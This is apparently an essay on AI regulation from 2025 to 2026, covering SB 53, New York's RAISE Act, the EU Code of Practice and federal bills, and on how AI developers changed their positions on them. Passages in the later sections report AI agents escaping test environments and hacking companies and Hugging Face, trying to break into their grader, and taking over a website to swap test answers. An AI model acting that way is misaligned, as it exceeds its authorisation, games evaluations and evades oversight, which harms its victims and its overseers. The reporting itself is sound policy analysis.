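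Cruz's Senate committee tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a shorter moratorium with him. Hendrix (2025) reports in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* that this compromise collapsed and that Blackburn joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1.

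The 99-1 vote overstates the opposition to preemption, since even Cruz voted to remove the provision once the deal had failed. It is also weak evidence of how senators saw the risks of frontier models. Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

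Trump tried another route on December 11, 2025, when he signed an executive order directing the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose some broadband funding. His advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would leave some state laws in place, such as those on child safety.

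An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Lehane had acknowledged in a footnote to OpenAI's March submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The order made the future of state laws less certain, but companies still had to comply with them.

### What the new state laws required

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. In July, after the moratorium had failed, Wiener announced the main provisions of SB 53. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) attributes both bills' emphasis on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

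| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in September 2025 | RAISE, as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in total |
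| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Limit on release | No release if the risk is unreasonable | None | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | None |
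| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million for each violation | $10 million, then $30 million |

SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's checks on cloud customers, along with its shutdown and liability provisions.

Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and its safeguards are poor. SB 1047 would have barred the developer from releasing the model if the risk was unreasonable, and the state could have sued if people died. RAISE, as first passed, would also have barred the release in New York. SB 53 leaves the decision to the developer, which must publish a summary of its risk assessment and follow its own safety plan. If that plan is lax, the developer may be able to release the model legally.

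SB 53 went further than developers' existing practice in a few places. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes a ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The July text also required developers to report a model that deceived them to escape monitoring, and to publish their assessments of risks from models they used only internally. Phillips-Robins and Singer noted that no major developer was publishing such assessments. The final law kept versions of both duties but let developers send summaries of the internal assessments to a state office instead of publishing them.

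New York governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December, after the bill's sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, replaced the test based on training costs with SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

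### Where the companies stood

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, five days before the legislature's final vote. By then, legislators had removed the audit requirement and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. TechNet, a trade group Anthropic had belonged to the year before, opposed the bill.

OpenAI took no formal position on SB 53, the main frontier AI bill before the legislature. On August 11, Lehane wrote to Newsom without naming the bill. He asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, by which he meant the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute. He also warned against burdening American companies while Chinese ones ignored state laws.

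Critics went through the letter line by line and pointed out that a company can sign the Code of Practice and then break it, and that California would have no power to enforce it. OpenAI's agreement with CAISI was voluntary, and CAISI was not a regulator. SB 53 required developers to publish their safety plans, whereas the Code asked for publication only where necessary. These objections are persuasive. Recognising another government's rules is a reasonable way to avoid duplicate paperwork only if those rules are binding and cover the same obligations.

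In Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that OpenAI could hardly claim to want federal leadership when it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". The federal scheme OpenAI proposed in its March submission was voluntary, which supports his first point. After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed a provision that lets the state accept some federal reporting rules in place of its own, a small part of what Lehane had requested.

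Meta waited until the legislature had passed SB 53, then called it a step in the right direction with room for improvement. Google took no position itself, but TechNet, which represents it, argued that the bill was too broad and that the disclosures it required could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses. xAI said nothing about the bill, although Musk had supported SB 1047.

| Company | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 in 2025 |
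|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Judged the final bill probably worth having, without endorsing it | Endorsed it before passage |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked the governor to accept other schemes instead |
| Google | Opposed it | Took no position of its own; TechNet opposed it |
| Meta | Objected to its requirements | Praised it mildly after passage |
| xAI | Musk supported it | Took no public position |

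RAISE met more resistance. Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, three groups with ties to Meta, opposed it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who led its policy work, said the company had no formal position but criticised the bill as too broad. He objected to the 72-hour deadline and feared that large fines for technical violations could hurt smaller companies. Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the sponsors, replied that he had written the bill to exclude small companies. The bill's $100 million threshold for training costs made his argument the stronger one. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the amended law when Hochul signed it, while continuing to ask for a federal one.

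### Cost, likelihood or design?

SB 53 applied to the same companies as SB 1047. If they were mainly concerned about cost, they should have preferred SB 53, the lighter bill, and most of them did. Transformer noted that SB 53 required a handful of companies to publish documents that most of them already published, though inconsistently.

Cost does not explain why TechNet still opposed the bill, or why OpenAI tried to replace it. Transformer also found that opponents had changed their complaints, from liability and jail in 2024 to paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. New complaints can be a sign of bargaining, although a different bill deserves different criticism. The complaint about conflicting state laws had some merit, since California and New York had set different deadlines and thresholds. But the two states' bills overlapped heavily on the costliest duty they shared,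 publishing a safety plan.

Companies may have timed their statements partly according to how likely SB 53 was to become law. Newsom had commissioned the expert report on which Wiener based the bill, so a veto would have been awkward. In early September Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticised SB 1047, put the chance that SB 53 would become law that month at about 75 percent. Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days later, and Meta praised it only after it had passed. But SB 53's prospects in the legislature hardly differed from those of SB 1047. The state Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, and it had voted almost unanimously for SB 1047.

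The bill's design explains more in Anthropic's case. SB 53 met three requests that Anthropic had made in 2024, on the reporting deadline, the content of safety plans and the checks on cloud customers. Clark's complaint about RAISE's 72-hour deadline repeated one that Anthropic had made about SB 1047, as we would expect if the objection was sincere. If Anthropic had simply backed whatever was likely to pass, it would not have criticised RAISE just after New York's legislature approved it. It may, however, have hoped that Hochul would demand changes, which she did. But Anthropic welcomed RAISE in December even though the 72-hour deadline remained, so that objection cannot have been decisive.

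Every change that Anthropic requested also made compliance cheaper or less risky, so the comparison can't fully separate objections to a bill's design from objections to its cost. A bill that met a company's design objections but cost it more would be a better test, but neither state passed one.

### A new audience

The companies changed their statements to the federal government even though no binding federal rule was approaching. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all adopted the administration's language about American dominance within weeks of the inauguration. If they had changed their tone only to head off regulation, they should have eased off once Biden's order was revoked, so a new political audience explains the timing better.

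DeepSeek's success is the most plausible alternative explanation, since it was new evidence that China was catching up. It could justify more urgency about competition, but it did not make advanced AI safer. Anthropic's test results that winter suggested the danger was growing, and OpenAI expected AGI within a few years. New evidence therefore explains some of the talk about China, but not Google's claim that policymakers had worried too much about risk.

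The requests for preemption, by contrast, were a response to approaching state rules. OpenAI cited the number of state bills and named SB 1047. The new administration was sympathetic to the companies, but they would have had reason to seek relief from state laws under any president.

OpenAI's statements about Europe varied most clearly with the audience. In March 2025, Lehane complained to the White House that some burdensome state bills were modelled on the EU's regulation of AI. In May, Altman told the Senate about European delays and added, "I don't want to live in Europe either." By August, Lehane was proposing the EU's Code of Practice to Newsom, a Democrat, as a substitute for California's own rules. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code, so it had a practical reason to prefer one set of duties to two, but its estimate of the harm from European-style rules had also changed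 with the audience.

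## The EU rules take effect, 2025 and 2026

The EU's Code of Practice was a month old when Lehane offered it to Newsom as a substitute for California's rules. It explains how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Those duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but no authority could enforce them until August 2, 2026, when the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, gained its enforcement powers. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

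### What the Code asks for

The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how, and the Code supplies a method. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter is for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

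Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework that lists the risks it will examine and the level at which each becomes unacceptable. It tests every new model against those levels, adds safeguards where needed, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The law firm Jones Day (2025) notes that the developer must explain its assessment in a Model Report before putting the model on the market. The developer must also protect the model from theft and unauthorised release throughout its life cycle.

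If tests showed that a new model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, the developer would have to add safeguards and explain in its report why the remaining risk was acceptable. It would send the report to the AI Office but would not have to wait for approval, so the model could be on sale before any official questioned the explanation.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but every developer has to obey the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other companies have to show it by other means. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing therefore had practical advantages even for a company that thought the dangers were exaggerated.

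### How the list of risks changed

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They went through three drafts and missed their original deadline of May 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Model developers had separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that everyone else had far less access. The workshops had a practical purpose, since few outsiders knew which tests a developer could run. But the developers would have to follow the finished text, so they had an interest in making it less demanding.

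The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, developers had to assess only four. Automated research was no longer a separate item, and discrimination had moved to a list of further risks that developers could consider. The final Code kept the four and added an instruction for developers to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

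The shorter list was closer to what the developers already tested for, mostly weapons and cyberattacks, but it kept manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from its voluntary Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The drafts do not show whose comments led to which changes, and an expert who worried mainly about catastrophe might have made the same cuts without any lobbying.

Some companies objected to the whole approach. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in February 2025 that the draft contained unworkable requirements and that Meta would not sign it as it stood. OpenAI later wrote that it had "advocated for greater simplification and harmonization" on behalf of smaller companies.

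### Who signed, and what they said

The experts published the final Code on July 10, 2025. OpenAI announced that month that it would sign, and has since pointed out that it was the first US company to do so. But OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* is mostly about data centres, schools and funds for start-ups. "Too often in Europe, the limelight has been taken by regulation," the company wrote, adding that it wanted to "flip the script". OpenAI described its safety practices near the end, without naming a specific danger. Four months earlier, Lehane had mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons to the White House. The audience explains some of the difference, since European governments wanted investment and the White House cared about national security.

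Anthropic said the Code advanced "transparency, safety and accountability", which it had long supported. It also cited an estimate that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s, and called for "flexible safety standards". It had taken a similar position with California's legislators on letting developers choose the content of their safety plans.

Google signed the code of practice with reservations. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports Google's warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, was worried about slower approvals, the exposure of trade secrets, and copyright rules that departed from existing EU law. These complaints were about the regulation rather than the risks it addressed, and the one about trade secrets resembled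 TechNet's objection to SB 53 that summer.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. The company said that it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but it called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". This was an unusually clear separation of the danger from the rest of the law. It was also convenient, because copyright rules can be expensive for a company that trains on huge amounts of text. xAI must still obey the Act on copyright and transparency, and without the Code it has to find its own way of proving that it does.

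Meta refused to sign the Code. Kaplan wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. PPC Land, a marketing news site, also gave legal uncertainty as the reason. Meta gave up advantages by refusing, so its refusal is better evidence of what it thought than a signature would have been. But Kaplan's objection was to the Code, and it is little evidence of how dangerous Meta thought its models were.

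Bertuzzi reported that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had spent the spring adopting the US government's language about American dominance, but they signed anyway. They probably thought European customers and legal certainty were worth annoying it.

### The calls for delay

A week before the Code came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both the rules for high-risk uses and the duties on general-purpose models, which were due to start in a month. The European arm of CCIA, the trade group that had opposed SB 1047, had also called for a pause. The Commission refused, and Mistral then signed the Code.

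In September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, still opposed a delay, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. She added that technical standards had to be ready. They were not, and in November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules that depended on them. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports delays of 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 months for high-risk products.

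| Rule | Original date | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement of those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models released before August 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

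Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, confirms that the amendment did not change enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. Frontier developers benefited indirectly, because many of their customers got more time to comply, and some of their own products may count as high-risk and get the same extension. But the part of the law that deals with catastrophic risk went ahead on schedule. Those who had asked for a two-year pause got a shorter one that covered only the rules about uses of AI.

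In its statement on signing the Code, OpenAI asked for compliance to be "as simple and streamlined as possible" for European start-ups and small businesses, but did not ask for a delay. Its concern about its customers' paperwork may be sincere, but a simpler law would also have made compliance easier for OpenAI.

### Access to models before August 2026

In the months before its powers began, the AI Office wanted to examine models with strong hacking abilities but could only ask companies for access. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos. Anthropic also declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman replied that once the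 powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to the model.

Anthropic agreed in June to share Mythos with the European Commission after months of requests, according to The Next Web. The approaching deadline may have helped to persuade it. It may also have wanted to settle how the Commission would keep the model secure, since a leak would have given outsiders a powerful hacking tool. Either way, Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to let the Commission look at its model, although it had described the dangers to Washington in more detail than any other company.

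### The first inquiries

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On July 30 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three companies during cybersecurity tests. Both AI companies had briefed the Commission by July 31, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead member on AI, complained to The Next Web about the Hugging Face case: "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

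The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. It can also recall a model from the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Office began by sending letters to more than 30 companies around the start of September. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said the letters were mostly about safety and copyright. Days later the Commission was "looking into" an incident in which OpenAI agents had left about 18,000 messages on a German website for programmers, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). The agents had used the site to swap answers to test questions.

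OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents. The Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said in October that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had therefore not found that either company broke the law.

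### Does the Act cover an escape from a test?

The Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market or in service, but the exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions. A model that breaks out of a laboratory test and attacks a real company fits neither category well, because nobody planned a real-world test.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, argues that the exemption covers these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, quotes him as saying it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that had been put into service. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission went further in a statement to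 MLex (2026), saying that using a model internally might itself count as placing it on the market.

Suppose a developer starts testing a model in March, the model escapes and attacks a European company in April, and the developer releases it in June. On Scannell's reading, the Act does not cover the attack. On the official's reading, the Act applies from April because the attack affects the market. If internal use counts as placing the model on the market, the Act could apply in March, before the model escapes.

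Scannell's reading fits the words of the exemption best, since a developer does not offer a model to anyone by losing control of it. But it would make the law weakest when a developer knows least about its model. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act could not create a "regulatory black hole" for escaped agents. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wanted the Commission to clarify its position and thought the law would need updating if the exemption proved too broad. Virkkunen had said the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

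The Commission may also be able to argue that the incidents amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, a possibility that people familiar with its plans raised with Bloomberg. The Code partly supports this argument, because signatories agree to protect their models throughout their life cycle. But the Code cannot add to the duties in the Act, so a court would still have to decide whether those duties begin before release.

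None of these arguments came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment, and the published accounts of the Euronews report include no response from them. They had briefed officials and handed over documents, which is consistent with accepting that the AI Office had a right to ask. If they later invoke the exemption, they will be making a claim about what the law covers, which will not mean that they think escaped agents are harmless.

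### Danger as a compliance category

OpenAI's fullest public account of severe risk for European regulators is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal document dated May 28, 2026. It serves as the public summary of OpenAI's safety framework under the Code and as its safety plan under SB 53. It defines a severe harm as one that could include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and it addresses the Code's four systemic risks.

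OpenAI's framework sets tiers of danger for three of the risks. A model reaches the second tier for loss of control if it can do complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even by a monitor that reads its reasoning. It reaches the third if no monitor can reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI called most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It set no tiers for manipulation, which it thought companies could best handle by monitoring models after release.

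The rules made OpenAI write about more dangers than it had chosen to cover on its own. This document covers manipulation, which the company had removed from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. Its definition of loss of control borrows from SB 53, including a list of crimes that a model might commit without human direction. This counts against the idea that binding rules simply make companies play down danger. But a company that writes about a risk because a law names it may not be more worried about that risk, and words like "exploratory" leave it wide discretion.

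OpenAI's public statements are easier to compare over time because it wrote one for Europe in July 2025 and another a year later, each shortly before a new stage of the law took effect. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, did not repeat the earlier complaint about regulation taking the limelight. It supported the Act's aims and twice asked for a "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" approach. It said more about safety than the 2025 statement and mentioned the misuse of OpenAI's models for cyberattacks, but it did not mention loss of control or the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI had disclosed that month.

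OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons for leaving out the attack. It had already described the attack elsewhere and was discussing it with the Commission, so its lawyers may have advised against saying more. Any company would probably also soften its tone towards regulation when its regulator is about to gain the power to fine it. Two statements aren't enough to establish the motive, but they suggest that in Europe OpenAI still acknowledged severe risks. It now presented them as categories in a compliance document and left the most alarming one out of its public message.

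There is less evidence about the other companies. Google and Meta argued mainly about the cost and clarity of the rules, as they had before the Act passed, and xAI endorsed the safety chapter while attacking the rest. Anthropic wrote more about Europe's economy in its statement on signing than it had about California's in its letters on SB 1047, but a short announcement and a letter on a bill are different kinds of text. OpenAI's and Anthropic's most careful statements to the EU about loss of control are probably their unpublished replies to the AI Office, because a misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.

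## The United States in 2026: stronger bills and louder warnings

By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a binding rule for frontier developers, but during the year its members drafted bills that included audits, a duty of care and even a power to block releases. Over the same months, OpenAI and Anthropic warned more loudly than before that people could lose control of AI. This counts against the view that companies play down danger as regulation approaches, unless the bills were never close to passing or the companies were reacting to something else.

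### June: a federal draft and two different requests

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft for comment before formally introducing it. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each would have to publish a safety framework explaining how it judged whether a model posed a "catastrophic risk". The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also have to cover the security of unreleased models and the dangers of models used only by the company's staff. Trahan's office said the bill would also set auditing standards.

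Fines under the draft could reach $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 allows at most $1 million for each violation. In exchange, the draft would have imposed a three-year preemption of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still have regulated the use of AI, and their attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards.

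Safety groups disliked the exchange. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft would turn the existing floor of state laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it offered too little to justify preemption. Obernolte and Trahan are also behind the FRONTIER Act. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) later treated that act as the stronger alternative to a bill Anthropic had drafted.

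Days before the House draft came out, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government test new models for up to 30 days before release. Compliance was voluntary, and Altman went to Washington to argue against making approval compulsory. Stanciuc reports that Altman wanted the Commerce Department to hire scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security, so he evidently still thought these dangers deserved expert attention. After meeting him, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "light touch" framework. The House draft mainly required safety plans and audits, so the compulsory approval Altman opposed was a stricter type of rule than the one the draft's sponsors had just proposed.

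Anthropic was asking for the stricter type of regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a day to say hello. The company also published a proposal, the Advanced AI Framework. Amodei looked back on both in a long post on December 6. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, translates the post in full. He says Anthropic moved from supporting transparency rules to supporting tests and audits that could stop a release. He also says that nobody had pressed the company to do this and that no other AI company had done it before. But in 2023 Altman asked the Senate for licenses and pre-release tests, and Microsoft proposed licensing too. By June 2026, Altman was arguing for the opposite position.

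Both companies faced the same draft bill, president and voluntary order but asked for opposite things, so the legislative calendar can't be the only reason for their positions.

### Three audits a year in Massachusetts

A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate divided the developers again, with Anthropic on one side and Google and OpenAI on the other. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the bill would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. SB 1047 would have required one audit a year, and Anthropic had complained to Newsom about its rules for auditors. Amodei later named Massachusetts, Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana as states where Anthropic had pushed for bills stronger than SB 53, according to 凤凰网.

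A developer that releases a new model every three months could put out several between yearly audits. Audits every four months would miss far fewer, and Anthropic, like other developers, would have to pay for them.

If Google and OpenAI objected mainly to a state acting on its own, their position matched what both had said since 2024 and 2025. In September, OpenAI backed a bill to require independent reviews, so by then it can't have opposed outside audits as such.

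In his December post, Amodei also explains why Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a bill with no audits. He says the company had drafted something stronger, but the bill's author had to compromise until at least one other large developer was willing to stay neutral. Anthropic regarded the result as a start. This is a participant's account of private talks, written to answer a critic, but it is consistent with Anthropic's support for stricter state bills the following year.

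### September: a resignation, an essay and the Senate

In September Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X and called for a pause in AI development to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Anthropic and its rivals as treating the post as a chance to advertise their own caution.

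In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) asked developers to slow the rate at which they made models more capable, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their performance.

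Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt in that attack and that the economic damage was minimal. He feared a more capable swarm with the same tendencies. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also wrote that OpenAI was not the only company to have such incidents, and that Anthropic had had similar but less severe ones.

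Amodei was now stressing a different danger. In his 2024 letter to Newsom, he had warned mainly of misuse, and in March 2025 Anthropic wrote to the White House at length about biological weapons but only briefly about loss of control. Some of the difference is due to format, since an essay gives a writer more freedom than a letter on a bill or a reply to a government consultation. But he had not previously made such a specific forecast about AI acting on its own.

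Amodei also explained that he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world, so studying their misbehaviour would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. He thought that current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and that an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the risk. He gave a better argument than most people do when they change position, because he specified what had to be different before a slowdown made sense.

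His plan had three steps. Each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic voluntarily committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

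VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that Altman agreed with the essay within hours, and that Hassabis and Musk backed its general direction. Agreeing with an essay doesn't commit anyone to much, but OpenAI had also paused the training and testing of its most capable models that month after an agent escaped from a training environment, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The company later said it had done this "at a real competitive cost".

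Reuters had published the outline of a Senate bill on September 11, the day before Amodei's essay, in a report summarised by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

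Three senators were running the talks: Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. Klobuchar wanted developers and government experts to test models together. Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats, and said his committee might hold a session to vote on amendments. He had cancelled one before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

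Amodei can't have written a long essay overnight in response to a news report. Anthropic may well have known about the talks already, since one of Reuters' sources was a lobbyist who took part in them. But in June Anthropic endorsed a power to block releases, which it would hardly have done if it hoped to prevent one.

Trump also opposed the bill. He dismissed calls for regulation as a "conspiracy", and Speaker Johnson largely deferred to him, according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), another AP report, carried by ABC News. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but few others in his party wanted to move quickly. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" after listing other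 things Congress had failed to do.

### The White House accord

On September 29 the leading developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. VandeHei and Allen describe it as the developers' promise to police themselves. In a later essay, Amodei wrote that the accord included recommendations for the whole industry similar to his own proposal for evaluators inside each company.

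A voluntary measure can reduce the pressure on legislators to act, as in the pollution model by Maxwell and colleagues. If the developers signed the accord for that reason, they would be expected to stop asking for a law afterward. OpenAI representatives had hinted at this thinking a few days before the signing, when they told reporters that the labs needed independent auditors if the government wouldn't regulate. But within nine weeks of the signing, Amodei was writing that voluntary measures were not enough, and Altman was asking for industry-wide limits.

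### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Its terms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises them, were these:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage.
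- The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.
- Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, provided that the payment did not depend on the results.
- An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
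- Federal law would preempt some state AI laws.

The word "imminent" limits when the government could block a release. If evaluators found that a model could help a skilled criminal shut down a regional power grid, causing about $2 billion in damage, but knew of nobody planning to try, the risk would be large and foreseeable. A developer could still argue that it was not imminent, and if a court agreed, the government would have to allow the release. Anthropic had used the same word in its requests to California in 2024. The 72-hour deadline here applied to the evaluator. Anthropic had objected to 72-hour deadlines in SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, where they applied to the developer.

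Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's leaked bill, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, quotes the phrase "viscerally angry". Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it looked as if the company had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. He also feared that passing it would use up a rare chance for stronger regulation. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive.

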